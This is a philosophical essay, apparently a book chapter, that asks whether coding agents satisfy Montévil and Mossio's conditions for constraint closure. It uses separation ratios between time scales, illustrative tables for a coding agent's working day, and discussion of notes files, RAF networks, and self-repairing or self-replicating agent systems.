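So far we have tested each part of an agent against a process that suited it, but in a working agent the parts operate together. An assistant that writes 65 tokens a second may be using notes from yesterday, code from last week and weights from last year. We can compare these parts using the separation ratio again, R = T/τ, where T is the average time between relevant changes to a part and τ is the time scale of the process. Montévil and Mossio point out that a constraint's stability is easy to explain when the constraint changes far more slowly than the process it channels, because it hardly changes while that process runs. How much more slowly it must change depends on how much error we can accept.

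### Treating a slow thing as fixed

Suppose someone puts a cold thermometer into a bath of warm water that is itself cooling. Let x be the thermometer's reading and c the temperature of the bath, both in degrees above room temperature:

dx/dt = (c − x) / τ

dc/dt = −c / T

In the first equation, the reading moves towards the temperature of the bath with a time scale τ. In the second, the bath cools towards room temperature with a time scale T. Mathematicians call such a pair a slow–fast system when T is much larger than τ. The usual shortcut is to freeze the slow variable, c, at its starting value and solve only the first equation.

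If the thermometer starts at room temperature and the bath starts 40 degrees above it, the frozen version predicts that the reading will rise by 25.3 degrees in a time τ. The exact solution gives a smaller rise, because the bath cools in the meantime.

| Separation ratio R | Exact rise after a time τ | Error from freezing the bath |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.7 degrees | 10.6 degrees |
| 10 | 23.9 degrees | 1.4 degrees |
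| 100 | 25.1 degrees | 0.15 degrees |
| 1,000 | 25.3 degrees | 0.015 degrees |

From R = 10 upwards, each tenfold increase in the ratio cuts the error about tenfold. Someone who needs the reading to be accurate to within half a degree can treat the bath as fixed at a ratio of 100 but not at a ratio of 10. Because the acceptable error depends on the purpose, Montévil and Mossio have good reason not to set a numerical threshold.

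In a footnote, Montévil and Mossio make a similar argument about a constraint that a slower process produces. If the constraint changes smoothly, in the mathematical sense, it is nearly constant over a short enough interval. The smoothness condition matters a great deal for software.

### When freezing fails

The bath cools gradually, but most parts of an agent change in jumps. An edit replaces a line of text all at once, and a new checkpoint replaces billions of numbers. A high ratio makes it less likely that someone will tip ice into the bath during a particular reading, but the error can still be large if they do.

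If the changes come at random, the chance that at least one falls within a process of length τ is 1 − e^(−1/R). This is 63 per cent when R is 1, about 10 per cent when R is 10, and 1 per cent when R is 100. Otherwise, the part doesn't change during the process and meets the conservation condition exactly. For the bath, the ratio measures how wrong the frozen version is, but for software it measures how often the assumption fails. We need other evidence to find out how much each failure matters.

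Changes to an agent don't always come at random times, either. Updates that come only between tasks never interrupt one. But an assistant that corrects its notes whenever a command fails will tend to change them during the tasks that depend on them, so the chance of a change during such a task can be far higher than the formula gives.

A thermometer's reading also always moves towards the temperature of the bath, so a small error in c produces only a small error in x. Text doesn't correct itself this way, because each token stays in place and affects the ones after it. If a slight change in the weights gives each decoding step a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a different token, an output of 1,000 tokens has only a 37 per cent chance of staying the same. The altered text may still do the job equally well, but a small change in the weights doesn't guarantee that it will.

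Finally, we can treat the bath's temperature as fixed only for a limited time. If τ is one minute and T is 100 minutes, the frozen version still predicts a thermometer reading 40 degrees above room temperature after 100 minutes, when the true figure is about 15. We can correct this by using the bath's current temperature for each new reading. Similarly, we can treat an agent's notes as fixed during each of a hundred tasks without assuming that they are the same in the first task and the last.

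### One coding agent's day

Suppose a coding agent spends eight hours on eight one-hour tasks. It alternates between writing 1,000 tokens and waiting 15 seconds for a tool, such as one that runs the project's tests. The table combines reported figures for different products with invented ones, so it doesn't describe any actual agent.

| Event | Time scale | Number in the working day | Source of the time scale |
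|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding step | 15 milliseconds | 960,000 | Speed of Fable 5, from Tirmazi and colleagues |
| Inference run | 15 seconds | 960 | Calculated for an assumed 1,000 tokens |
| Tool call | 15 seconds | 960 | Illustrative |
| Task | 1 hour | 8 | Illustrative |
| New checkpoint | Every 5 hours | 1 or 2 | Cursor's figure for Composer |
| Edit to CLAUDE.md | Every 23.8 hours | Usually 0 or 1 | Median from Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues |
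| Harness release | Every 7 days | Usually 0 | Illustrative |

We can now calculate the separation ratio of each part for three processes: adding a token, finishing a task, and completing a 30-day project. The next table adds a file that the agent is repairing and, for comparison, weights that stay in service for a year and a single line of an instruction file. The 20 minutes between edits to the file under repair and the seven days between harness releases are illustrative. The other figures come from the sources already discussed, but the CLAUDE.md figure is a median, and the ratio strictly requires an average.

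| Part | Time between changes | One token | One task | 30-day project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File under repair | 20 minutes | 80,000 | 0.33 | 0.0005 |
| Weights replaced every five hours | 5 hours | 1.2 million | 5 | 0.007 |
| CLAUDE.md as a whole | 23.8 hours | 5.7 million | 24 | 0.03 |
| Harness | 7 days | 40 million | 168 | 0.23 |
| Weights in service for a year | 1 year | 2.1 billion | 8,760 | 12 |
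| One line of an instruction file | 21 months | 3.7 billion | 15,000 | 21 |

Every part easily passes the conservation test over a single token. The file under repair fails it over a task, as it should, because the task is to change that file. The weights that change every five hours are a borderline case, because on a regular schedule about one task in five would start on one checkpoint and finish on another.

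Over the whole project, only the last two parts have a ratio above 1. The project would go through 144 checkpoints (one every five hours), about 30 versions of CLAUDE.md and four releases of the harness. So the same weights can constrain every token of a project without constraining the project as a whole.

Knowing whether a part of an agent consists of weights, code or notes doesn't tell us how quickly it changes relative to the other parts. Weights that stay in service for a year are the slowest part, followed by the program code, the notes and the text. But weights replaced every five hours change nearly five times as often as CLAUDE.md and more than 30 times as often as the harness. One line in an instruction file may well outlast both sets of weights.

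Some of the project's low ratios are probably underestimates, because the table counts every release and every edit as a relevant change. A new version of the harness may change only the screen colours. If one release in ten affected anything the project relied on, the harness's ratio would rise from 0.23 to 2.3. But making that correction requires someone to decide what the project relies on.

### Does the analyst choose the result?

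A critic could object that these decisions determine the answer, so the classification seems to depend more on the analyst than on the agent. Everything in the table passes the conservation test when the process is a token, but almost nothing does when it is a month's project. For the project, the ratio is 0.03 if the analyst considers CLAUDE.md as a whole and 21 if the analyst considers a single line.

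Philosophers of biology have raised the same objection about organisms. An enzyme normally counts as a constraint on the molecule it transforms. But some enzymes have to change shape when they bind to that molecule before they can transform it. While the enzyme changes shape, the molecule stays intact and affects the enzyme. An analyst who chooses to study this shorter process can treat the molecule as the constraint and the enzyme as the thing that changes.

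The critics also argue that a system without closure under one description can have it under a more detailed one. We can treat a candle flame as a single structure that maintains itself, or divide it into a hot zone that vaporises wax and a rising current of air that draws in fresh oxygen. The heat drives the current and the current feeds the heat, so the divided flame appears to have two constraints that maintain each other. The critics conclude that if closure depends on how finely somebody divides the system, it isn't an objective feature that separates organisms from flames.

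In a coding agent, the weights and the text can reverse roles. While the model writes an answer, its weights stay the same and the text grows. When a trainer later uses a batch of such texts to adjust the model, the texts are a constraint on the production of new weights, since different texts would have led to different weights and the trainer doesn't alter the texts by reading them.

Montévil and Mossio would not regard this reversal as a problem, because they hold that a constraint is always relative to a process and a time scale. Once someone has specified both, whether the weights changed during the process is a matter of fact, just as it is a fact that a passenger on a moving train is at rest relative to the train and in motion relative to the track. This seems a good answer to the enzyme example and to the worry that the time scales of a token and a project give different results.

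The flame is harder to deal with because critics use it to question how many constraints a system has. Montévil and Mossio acknowledge that closure depends on which processes one considers. They allow a biologist to group processes and to leave out aspects of the organism that hardly affect the part under study. They also say every actual description of closure in a living system is partial, since nobody has a complete list of an organism's constraints.

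Their conditions do limit these choices. An analyst can't count something as a constraint if it makes a negligible difference or if the process alters its relevant features. But the conditions don't obviously rule out the divided flame, because the current of air can keep its shape while the air itself passes through. Montévil and Mossio could accept that result, since they say that a system with closure need not be an organism, and they leave open whether some non-living natural systems have it. The cost is that closure would then do less to distinguish organisms from everything else. (Others defend the theory as a source of models, to be judged by how well they guide experiments.)

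The dispute therefore affects the two parts of the theory differently. There is a definite answer to whether a given part of an agent is a constraint on a given process, at least once we know how much change matters. Whether a set of parts is closed also depends on how someone divides the system, and an analyst looking for closure can keep dividing until a loop appears.

López-Díaz and Gershenson propose a safeguard against this. They accept that an analysis of closure always takes some perspective, but deny that the perspective has to be arbitrary. Investigators should state the phenomenon and the time period, include the constraints needed to explain the phenomenon, and then repeat the analysis with other reasonable time scales, boundaries and ways of dividing the system. If the result stays the same, it is less likely to come from a convenient choice.

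We can test this on the agent by varying the length of a task from half an hour to three hours. The ratio for CLAUDE.md falls from 48 to 8, and the ratio for the five-hour weights falls from 10 to 1.7. The ratio for the weights that stay in service for a year never falls below 2,900. The result is robust for the year-long weights and fairly robust for CLAUDE.md. A claim that the five-hour weights are a constraint on a task needs to include the length of the task.

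*Modeling non-dual awareness via constraint closure* argues that analyses describing organisms as closed networks of processes usually assume a structure that stays similar enough, at a certain level of detail and time scale, for the analysis to work. This assumption is usually harmless for metabolism, but less so for a nervous system, which keeps reorganising its connections. An agent is like metabolism in this respect during a single run, but like a nervous system over a month in which its weights, notes and code all change.

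### What logs settle and what they leave open

A biologist has to work out from experiments when an enzyme was made and how long it lasted, but software can record such things as they happen. Well-kept logs give the start and end of each run and tool call, the text the model received, the version of the weights that produced each token, and the time and content of every change to a file. They also divide the activity into units, such as tokens, whose boundaries analysts will agree on, though they may disagree about where one process in a cell ends and the next begins.

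Suppose, for example, that the logs of one task contain these entries:

- 10:00: The user asks the agent to fix a fault.
- 10:05: The agent runs the tests with a command from CLAUDE.md, and the command fails.
- 10:20: The provider switches to a new checkpoint.
- 10:40: The agent corrects the command in CLAUDE.md.
- 10:50: The agent runs the tests with the corrected command.
- 11:00: The agent reports that it has fixed the fault.

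We know from the logs that both the weights and CLAUDE.md changed during the hour. Whether the change to CLAUDE.md was relevant depends on the process. It was relevant to testing the program, because the agent used the old command at 10:05 and the new one at 10:50. It was probably irrelevant to how the agent named its variables, if the file's rules about names stayed the same. An analyst studying the testing and another studying the variable names can therefore correctly reach different answers about the same file.

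The logs also don't establish when the task began. If it began with the user's request, both the weights and the file changed during the task. If we count only the final, successful attempt, which began at 10:50, both stayed the same. The user's purpose can help settle this. Explaining why the whole job took an hour requires including the failed command, but explaining why the final tests passed may not.

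Logs are also not enough to establish whether a particular rule has causal power, because they don't show what the model would have written without it. They are not enough to establish which parts belong to the agent either. They can record that a new checkpoint arrived from the provider, but whether the provider's training system is part of the agent or of its surroundings depends on the question being asked.

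The person who needs the logs may not have all of them. The user's computer holds the history of CLAUDE.md, but the provider's machines hold the history of the weights. If the provider updates a model without changing its name, a user may see a sudden change in the agent's behaviour and have no record of the cause.

### Giving each relation its own time lag

A diagram of which parts depend on which does not show how long each dependence takes. An arrow from the weights to the text looks the same as an arrow from the text to the next version of the weights, although the first takes 15 milliseconds and the second takes hours. Several theorists have therefore built models in which each relation has its own delay.

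According to López-Díaz and Gershenson, Korbak took an early approach in 2023 by representing Rosen's diagrams of organisms as probabilistic networks that unfold over time. Rosen called these diagrams (M, R)-systems, for metabolism and repair. López-Díaz, Sayama and Gershenson (2024), in *The Origin and Evolution of Information Handling*, applied the method to (F, A)-systems, for fabrication and assembly, which are a later version of Rosen's scheme by the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr.

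Their model has three processes. The first, φ, turns raw materials into components. The second, ψ, turns components into whatever carries out φ. The third, θ, produces whatever carries out ψ, and itself depends on the products of ψ. Each process has its own time scale, and López-Díaz and colleagues compare these by subtraction:

Δφ = τφ − τψ

Δψ = τψ − τθ

Δθ = τθ − τψ

They then apply Montévil and Mossio's result that a closed system must have at least one positive difference and one negative one. In this model, however, Δθ equals −Δψ, so one difference is positive and the other negative unless ψ and θ have exactly the same time scale. The requirement follows from how the model arranges its processes, so real measurements that satisfied it would not be evidence of closure.

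The network that represents these processes is an *asynchronous dynamic Bayesian network*. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables in which each variable has a probability distribution that depends on the variables with arrows pointing to it. It is dynamic if it covers a series of moments and has arrows from earlier moments to later ones. It is asynchronous if different arrows can have different delays. One factor in the model of López-Díaz and colleagues, for example, is

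p(φ at time t + τ | A at time t + τ, Z at time t)

where A is the raw material and Z is what ψ produced earlier. The process φ thus uses present materials and machinery from the past. Multiplying all such factors together gives the probability of a complete history.

In this version, τ is the longest of the three time scales, and every variable advances by τ. This would be a serious drawback for an agent. If the slowest relation in our imaginary agent took five hours, up to 600,000 decoding steps would fall between one moment of the model and the next. If we used 15 milliseconds for every variable instead, the model would have 1.2 million moments between two checkpoints, and the weights would stay the same in nearly all of them.

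López-Díaz and Gershenson avoid this in the general form of their later model, where each variable depends on others at delays of its own. They also add sensing and response, so that signals from outside can affect what the system does. For a coding agent, three of the factors might look like this:

| Factor | Delay |
|---|---|
| p(next token, given the text so far and the weights and notes in use) | 15 milliseconds |
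| p(new notes, given the old notes and the record of the last task) | about 1 hour |
| p(new weights, given the old weights and users' recent sessions) | about 5 hours |

Faster models increase some separations of time scales but not others, because some delays in an agent depend on a count of events rather than on hours or minutes. López-Díaz and colleagues also describe their system as an abstract machine in which each catalyst has a counter that goes up by one whenever the catalyst acts. After a fixed number of uses, the system reaches a state that they call death. Similarly, the harness starts compaction when the text reaches a certain length. Suppose this happens after every 100,000 tokens. If the model becomes twice as fast, compactions come twice as often, but there are still 100,000 decoding steps between them. By contrast, the separation ratio of five-hour weights for a single step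 doubles from 1.2 million to 2.4 million.

López-Díaz and Gershenson describe such a network only as one acceptable way to represent a system with closure, once someone has identified the closure by other means. The same mathematics could describe a thermostat or a water cycle, so a good fit to an agent's logs would not prove that the agent was closed.

They also criticise Korbak for not adequately explaining why the diagrams need time, other than as a convenient representation. Their own explanation is that living constraints are precarious. This applies less well to a stored checkpoint, which can last for years without renewal. An agent's notes and weights mostly change because somebody wants different ones. A cell can't put off renewing an enzyme for longer than its supply lasts, whereas a company can put off training a new checkpoint indefinitely.

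### The data such a model would need

Identifying closure has to come first, and López-Díaz and Gershenson propose six steps for it. They wrote these steps for biological and synthetic systems, but it is easy to see what each would require from a coding agent.

| Step | Data from a coding agent |
|---|---|
| Specify what to explain | What counts as a task, when it starts and ends, and how to measure success |
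| Separate constraints from faster processes | The time of every token, tool call, edit, release and change of checkpoint |
| Draw a graph of what produces or maintains what | For each change, the person or program that made it and the material they used |
| Test whether each candidate matters | Repeated runs with one part removed or exchanged |
| Test whether the system can restore it | Trials in which somebody deletes or damages a part, with a record of who or what repaired it |
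| Test whether the result is robust | The same analysis with other task lengths, boundaries and ways of grouping the parts |

Ordinary logs cover most of the second step and some of the third. A commit shows who or what changed a line, but not always why. If an agent adds a rule to its notes, the cause may be a failed test, a remark by the user or a passage in a document it has just read. To help trace the cause, the harness would have to record what was in the context window when the model wrote the rule, and even that would only narrow down the possibilities.

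The fourth step is easier with software than with cells, since an engineer can save an agent's state and run it again with one change. López-Díaz and Gershenson warn against "fat-handed" interventions, which alter more than the investigator intended. For example, deleting CLAUDE.md removes its instructions but also shortens the text that the model reads, and either could change the result. Replacing the file with neutral text of the same length would help separate the two effects. For a hosted model, only the provider can run the corresponding test on the weights.

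Even perfect logs would contain few examples of the slowest changes. If our agent worked eight hours a day for 30 days, it would carry out 28.8 million decoding steps. The same month would include 144 new checkpoints, about 30 edits to CLAUDE.md and four releases of the harness. The decoding steps would provide ample data for estimating how the weights affect the next token, but four releases are far too few to estimate how problems in one version of the harness affect the next version.

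Collecting logs from a thousand users would show more changes to the instruction files, since each project has its own, but not to the weights or the harness if all the users had the same ones. There would still be only 144 new checkpoints and four harness releases. An investigator would have to follow the system for years to see enough of these changes, and in that time the developers might well replace the training method or redesign the harness, so that later changes no longer followed the earlier pattern.

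## Does an agent system produce the constraints it runs on?

Most parts of a coding agent pass the test for a constraint on some process. That doesn't show that the agent maintains itself, because the test doesn't cover where a part came from. Montévil and Mossio's fourth definition, which defines closure, also requires every constraint in the set to depend directly on another member and to help produce another. To apply it, we have to find out what produces each part of the agent.

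### What makes each part?

Our example is a coding assistant in ordinary use that keeps notes for itself between sessions. It has weights, a harness, a system prompt and a notes file. We treat the copy of the notes in the context window as a fifth part, because the file can change while the copy stays the same.

The provider's training programs make the weights, using texts and rewards that its staff select. Models write some of the texts. In Constitutional AI, a method Barandiaran and Almendros describe, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and the trainer then adjusts the model towards the revised answers. But people write the principles, and the assistant on a user's computer takes no part in the training. Developers produce the harness, often with help from coding models, and the provider or the user writes the original system prompt.

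The agent produces only two of its constraints, the notes file and the loaded copy of that file. The harness makes the copy from the file. The model writes each new note, influenced by its weights, the system prompt and the notes already loaded, and the harness then saves it.

| Part | What makes it | Does another part help make it? | Does it help make another part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider's training system | No | Yes, the notes file |
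| Harness | Developers | No | Yes, the loaded copy and the notes file |
| Original system prompt | The provider or the user | No | Yes, the notes file |
| Loaded copy of the notes | The harness, from the notes file | Yes | Yes, the notes file |
| Notes file | The model and the harness | Yes | Yes, the loaded copy |

The weights, the harness and the original prompt resemble C₅ in Montévil and Mossio's abstract example, which helps to produce other constraints but comes from outside. They therefore can't belong to a closed set. The agent might still contain a closed set, because such a set can rely on external constraints, but only the notes file and the loaded copy are candidates for membership.

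### A loop with two members

The notes file and its loaded copy form a loop. The file determines what the harness loads, and the loaded copy influences what the model adds to the file. The first dependence is faster than the second, since loading the notes is much quicker than writing a new one.

The requirement of direct dependence is harder to meet. The loaded copy depends directly on the file, because loading is the last step in making the copy. In the other direction, the model composes a note and the harness then saves it, so the new words in the file depend directly on the harness's file-writing tool, which is outside the set, and only indirectly on the loaded copy. On this reading, the graph is open at the file, so the set isn't closed.

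An analyst could get round this by treating composing and saving as one process. The dependence would then be direct, and the loop would pass the test. Montévil and Mossio allow something similar when they group the constraints that act along a chain of processes, such as the proteins that help a new protein to fold. But whether two pieces of text count as a closed set would then depend on how finely the analyst divides the writing of a note.

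Another difficulty remains even with grouping. Suppose the file contains line A on Monday, and the agent adds line B partly because of A's content. On Tuesday both lines influence the writing of line C. B depends on A, and C depends on both, but A depends on neither of them. We can't treat the lines as a single lasting constraint, like a population of enzyme molecules, because B doesn't replace A. B has different content and affects other work.

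When a model rewrites its notes in full, as in Dynamic Cheatsheet, the old version of each line guides how the model writes its replacement. This makes such notes closer to the biological case.

The agent may not need the loop to keep running. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, accept that a river digs and alters the bed that guides it, but deny that the water cycle determines its own existence, because the cycle would continue even if the river did not alter its bed. Similarly, the coding assistant would still call the model and run tools if it had no notes, whereas a cell that stopped making enzymes would die. The assistant's work might be worse without notes, as in the AppWorld tests.

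### Systems that make more of their own parts

Some experimental systems have dependences that an ordinary assistant lacks. *Dalek* (2026) describes an agent machine that repairs itself by restoring its structure to match a specification. In one test with a live language model, the machine wrote, compiled and installed a part it lacked, and its offspring inherited an exact copy. In another, a neighbouring machine revived one that had been killed. The target of a repair must exist before the repair begins, but it can come from the machine's own history or from an outside specification.

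In such a system, the harness depends on the weights through the code the model writes. This dependence doesn't bring the weights into a closed set, because new code doesn't make new weights. But the program parts could form a closed set among themselves if each helped to rebuild another, with the weights as an outside condition.

A dependence that led back to the weights would change the graph more. *Layered Mutability* (2026) uses the term "autopoietic closure" for the point at which an agent's outputs become part of the data that reshapes the agent. It warns that such an agent may learn increasingly from feedback it has selected, and so become more coherent but less responsive to outside correction. Cursor's Composer partly fits this description because sessions with one checkpoint supply the training data for the next, but users' reactions still provide outside correction.

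The weights and the training texts then depend directly on each other. The weights channel the steps that produce the texts, and the texts channel the training that produces the new weights. If we treat the trainer and the computers as external constraints, this pair fits the fourth definition better than the notes do. But we have to count successive checkpoints as one constraint, even though training is meant to change the weights.

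López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that an autonomous system differs from a flame or a vortex because it must produce and repair its own constraints to keep existing. Composer doesn't have to do this, because it could keep working without further training.

Performance tests can provide evidence about some of these dependences, but not about closure as a whole. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes two such tests. A system has "maintenance closure" if, without human patches, it keeps at least a set share of its original score for a set number of days through interface changes and software library updates. A program that these changes happened not to break would pass without making or repairing anything. "Expansion closure" requires a system to find and install a new tool that improves its results, and the improvement must disappear when testers remove the tool.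 Passing this test is good evidence that the system has acquired a constraint with causal power, but the tool may do nothing to maintain the system.

### Does the verdict on language models apply to agents?

Barandiaran and Almendros address the question using three conditions for autonomous agency that Barandiaran and others proposed in 2009. The first, *individuality*, requires a system to produce or at least sustain itself, and by doing so to distinguish itself from its surroundings. The other two require it to have its own norms and to be the source of its interaction with the environment.

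A bacterium meets the first condition because its metabolism produces both its own chemical network and the membrane around it. A language model doesn't, because people and external tools bring it into existence and keep it available. Barandiaran and Almendros add that even identifying the system is hard. It could be the text passing through the model, the fixed series of operations that transforms the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it processes.

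The verdict rests on two facts. A language model is not the product of its own activity, and that activity doesn't directly affect the model. The second no longer holds once an agent rewrites its own files, because the new text changes what the agent does in later sessions. But the agent's activity still doesn't produce the weights, and it usually doesn't produce the harness. An agent is therefore partly a product of its own activity, but it produces much less of itself than it receives.

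Barandiaran and Almendros also consider memory, tools and other additions that turn models into agents. They compare a language model to Leonard Shelby, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. They accept that such additions can make a system less dependent on its latest prompt, which helps with the third condition, but they don't think the additions supply individuality or norms.

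This verdict seems right for an ordinary notes file, but it is stricter than their own theory, which doesn't restrict individuality to metabolism. A person's habits can also form a self-sustaining network, because acting on a habit strengthens it and the habits together shape who the person is. An agent's files would come closer to this if following a note helped to preserve it.

Most notes don't become more durable with use, as a person's habits do. An instruction to run the tests is no more durable after an agent has followed it a hundred times. Something more like a habit may occur in the context window, where each reply that begins with "STATUS:" gives the model another example to copy. But the pattern lasts only as long as the examples remain in the context. The comparison with a person's habits would be convincing only if an agent had many such patterns that supported one another and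 carried over between sessions. Masumori and colleagues, whose OpenLife agents rewrote their own identity files, don't claim to have found closure.

### Self-sustaining organisation within a task

Vieira and Gabora are more willing to find something like closure inside a language model. They use the theory of *RAF networks*, which researchers developed to study how sets of chemicals could sustain themselves at the origin of life. (RAF stands for "reflexively autocatalytic and foodset-derived".) The *food set*, F, contains whatever is available from the environment. A set of reactions R is a RAF set if it meets two conditions:

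1. Every reaction in R has at least one catalyst that is in F or that a reaction in R produces.
2. Starting from F, the reactions in R can produce all the ingredients they need.

If C(r) is the set of catalysts of a reaction r, the first condition is

C(r) ∩ (F ∪ products(R)) ≠ ∅ for every r in R

The RAF condition is weaker than Montévil and Mossio's definition, because the catalysts can come from the food set. Suppose a bakery gets both its flour and its oven from outside. Baking turns the flour into bread, with the oven as the catalyst, so this reaction alone is a RAF set. The oven doesn't qualify under the fourth definition, because nothing in the set helped to make it.

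The difference matters when Vieira and Gabora apply the theory to transformers. Their food set includes the input tokens and what the model learned in training. They treat each attention operation as a reaction catalyzed by a vector called the query, which determines which earlier information the model combines. Each layer computes its queries from the previous layer's output. This chain can meet both RAF conditions, but no later layer helps produce an earlier one. To find a set that satisfies the fourth definition, we have to remove the first layer's queries because nothing in the set produces them. Nothing then produces the second layer's queries, so we have to remove those too, and so on until nothing is left.

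Vieira and Gabora propose that a prompt with a few worked examples causes a temporary RAF set to form, which organises the model's activity around the task and dissolves when the prompt changes. They therefore find organisation within a task but no lasting closure. They also point out that these temporary structures depend on prompts that users supply.

They support the proposal with three small experiments:

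- In a simulated network of 20 elements and 50 possible reactions, the largest RAF set had fewer than five reactions when the chance that a given element catalysed a given reaction was below about 0.12. Above about 0.15, it grew rapidly to include most of them.
- In a random network of 100 points, a large connected group appeared once the chance of a link between two points reached about 1 per cent, as mathematicians had long known it would.
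- In a two-layer transformer trained on an artificial language, attention became more concentrated on particular tokens as training went on.

The first experiment shows that large RAF sets can appear suddenly in random networks, but it doesn't involve a language model. The third uses a small language model, but Vieira and Gabora didn't check whether it contained a RAF set, and concentrated attention is not one. They describe the experiments as illustrations and leave computing RAF sets in real models to future work. Their verdict on AI systems is therefore an interpretation of how transformers work, not a measurement.

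An agent with a notes file also complicates the verdict on persistence. Vieira and Gabora suggest that future networks should generate their own prompts, and an agent that loads its own notes already partly does this. If a prompt can set off a temporary RAF set, loading the same notes again later might set off a similar one. The stored text would then persist across contexts, but the organisation inside the model would form anew each time.

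### Is closure too easy to achieve?

Suppose an agent has two one-sentence notes, each containing an instruction to restore the other from a backup whenever it is missing. If somebody deletes one note, the agent follows the other and restores the deleted one. If we count composing and saving as one process, each note depends on the other for its repair, so even two one-sentence notes seem to have closure.

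Philosophers have raised a similar objection to organisational theories in biology. Christopher Boorse imagined a laboratory hose that leaks a gas, which knocks out any scientist who tries to seal the leak. The leak persists because it knocks out scientists, but nobody would call that its function. Garson (2017) argues in *Against Organizational Functions* that theories which derive a part's function from its contribution to its own persistence are too liberal to exclude such cases.

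The hose doesn't satisfy Montévil and Mossio's definition, because it has only one candidate constraint. Garson's main example, panic disorder, is harder to dismiss. After a panic attack, a person may watch for unusual bodily sensations, mistake one for a heart attack, and panic again. The person may also avoid whatever set off the first attack, such as a yoga posture, and never discover that it was harmless. The watchfulness, the false beliefs and the attacks help keep the disorder going in different ways, yet psychologists regard it as a dysfunction.

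One reply is that panic disorder doesn't count as closed on its own because it exists within an organism, and Montévil and Mossio reserve closure for the largest set of mutually dependent constraints. Garson considers a related reply, which ties functions to the survival of the whole organism, and objects that the theory's defenders can't consistently make this restriction when they also apply the theory to ecosystems. The rule about the largest set wouldn't exclude the two notes, because the rest of the agent isn't closed. If the notes qualified at all, they would be the largest closed set in the agent.

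Garson's paper criticises the organisational approach as a theory of functions, but allows that it may work better as a theory of autonomy or individuality. The two notes, however, are as much a problem for a theory of autonomy as panic disorder is for a theory of functions. Anyone who uses the fourth definition as a sufficient test of self-maintenance has to accept that the notes maintain themselves, or add a condition that excludes them. The obvious condition to add is that the parts must need constant renewal, as enzymes do and the notes don't.

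Defenders of the theory also answer that closure is meant as a deliberately general idea for building models, not as a definition that a single counterexample could refute. They would judge it by whether the models lead to good experiments. Researchers have used it this way to study how mammary cells form tissue in culture, where they can add or remove constraints and observe the effect. Montévil and Mossio also say they want to describe general features of closure that others might use to develop models.

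On this view, we should ask what we learn by modelling the notes as a closed set. The model predicts that the agent will restore either note if the other survives, but neither if somebody deletes both. This is probably correct, but we could have predicted it by reading the notes. A model of closure would be more useful for a system with hundreds of parts that repair one another, where it could show which combinations of losses the system can't recover from. But if closure is only a tool for building models, finding that it fits an agent doesn't establish that the agent maintains itself as an organism does.

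### Does an agent have to make its own machines?

The agent's weights, harness and hardware all come from outside, but this alone doesn't show that the agent can't maintain itself. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) answers a closely related objection, that a language model can't count as alive because it depends on machines and code it didn't make. He replies that no known organism builds itself entirely from scratch. Humans need a mate to reproduce and have to get certain amino acids from food. A virus relies on its host for its whole metabolism and for the machinery that copies it.

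*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a stricter view of self-reproduction. It argues that copying a file doesn't qualify, because the operating system does the copying and isn't part of the file. But it follows von Neumann in treating reproduction as the assembly of existing elements, so even on this view a machine doesn't have to make everything it uses.

Hintze is right that needing outside help doesn't disqualify a system, and Montévil and Mossio would agree. But the examples involve two kinds of help, since amino acids are materials, which the body uses up, while the host's copying machinery is a constraint, which the virus uses but doesn't make. Hintze mainly applies a Darwinian definition of life, which requires reproduction with inherited variation. The difference doesn't matter under that definition, because a virus can evolve using its host's machinery.

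The difference does matter for closure, because the virus doesn't help produce its host's ribosomes and so can't form a closed set with them. An agent that runs on a provider's weights and computers is in much the same position. The virus therefore shows that a system can reproduce and evolve without being closed, which supports Hintze's argument about life but not the claim that an agent has closure.

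Hintze also considers definitions of life based on self-production, and thinks language models come close to meeting them, because models already write code and data that developers use to train and run models. These dependences are real, but they usually connect different models and pass through the companies that build them. To cover them all, we would have to expand the system to include training programs, data centres, chip factories and the people who run them. Some of the dependences would then be indirect, like those between Montévil and Mossio's hunters and cooks. If this larger system turned out to be closed, it would maintain itself as a whole, and a coding assistant on somebody's computer would be one of its products.
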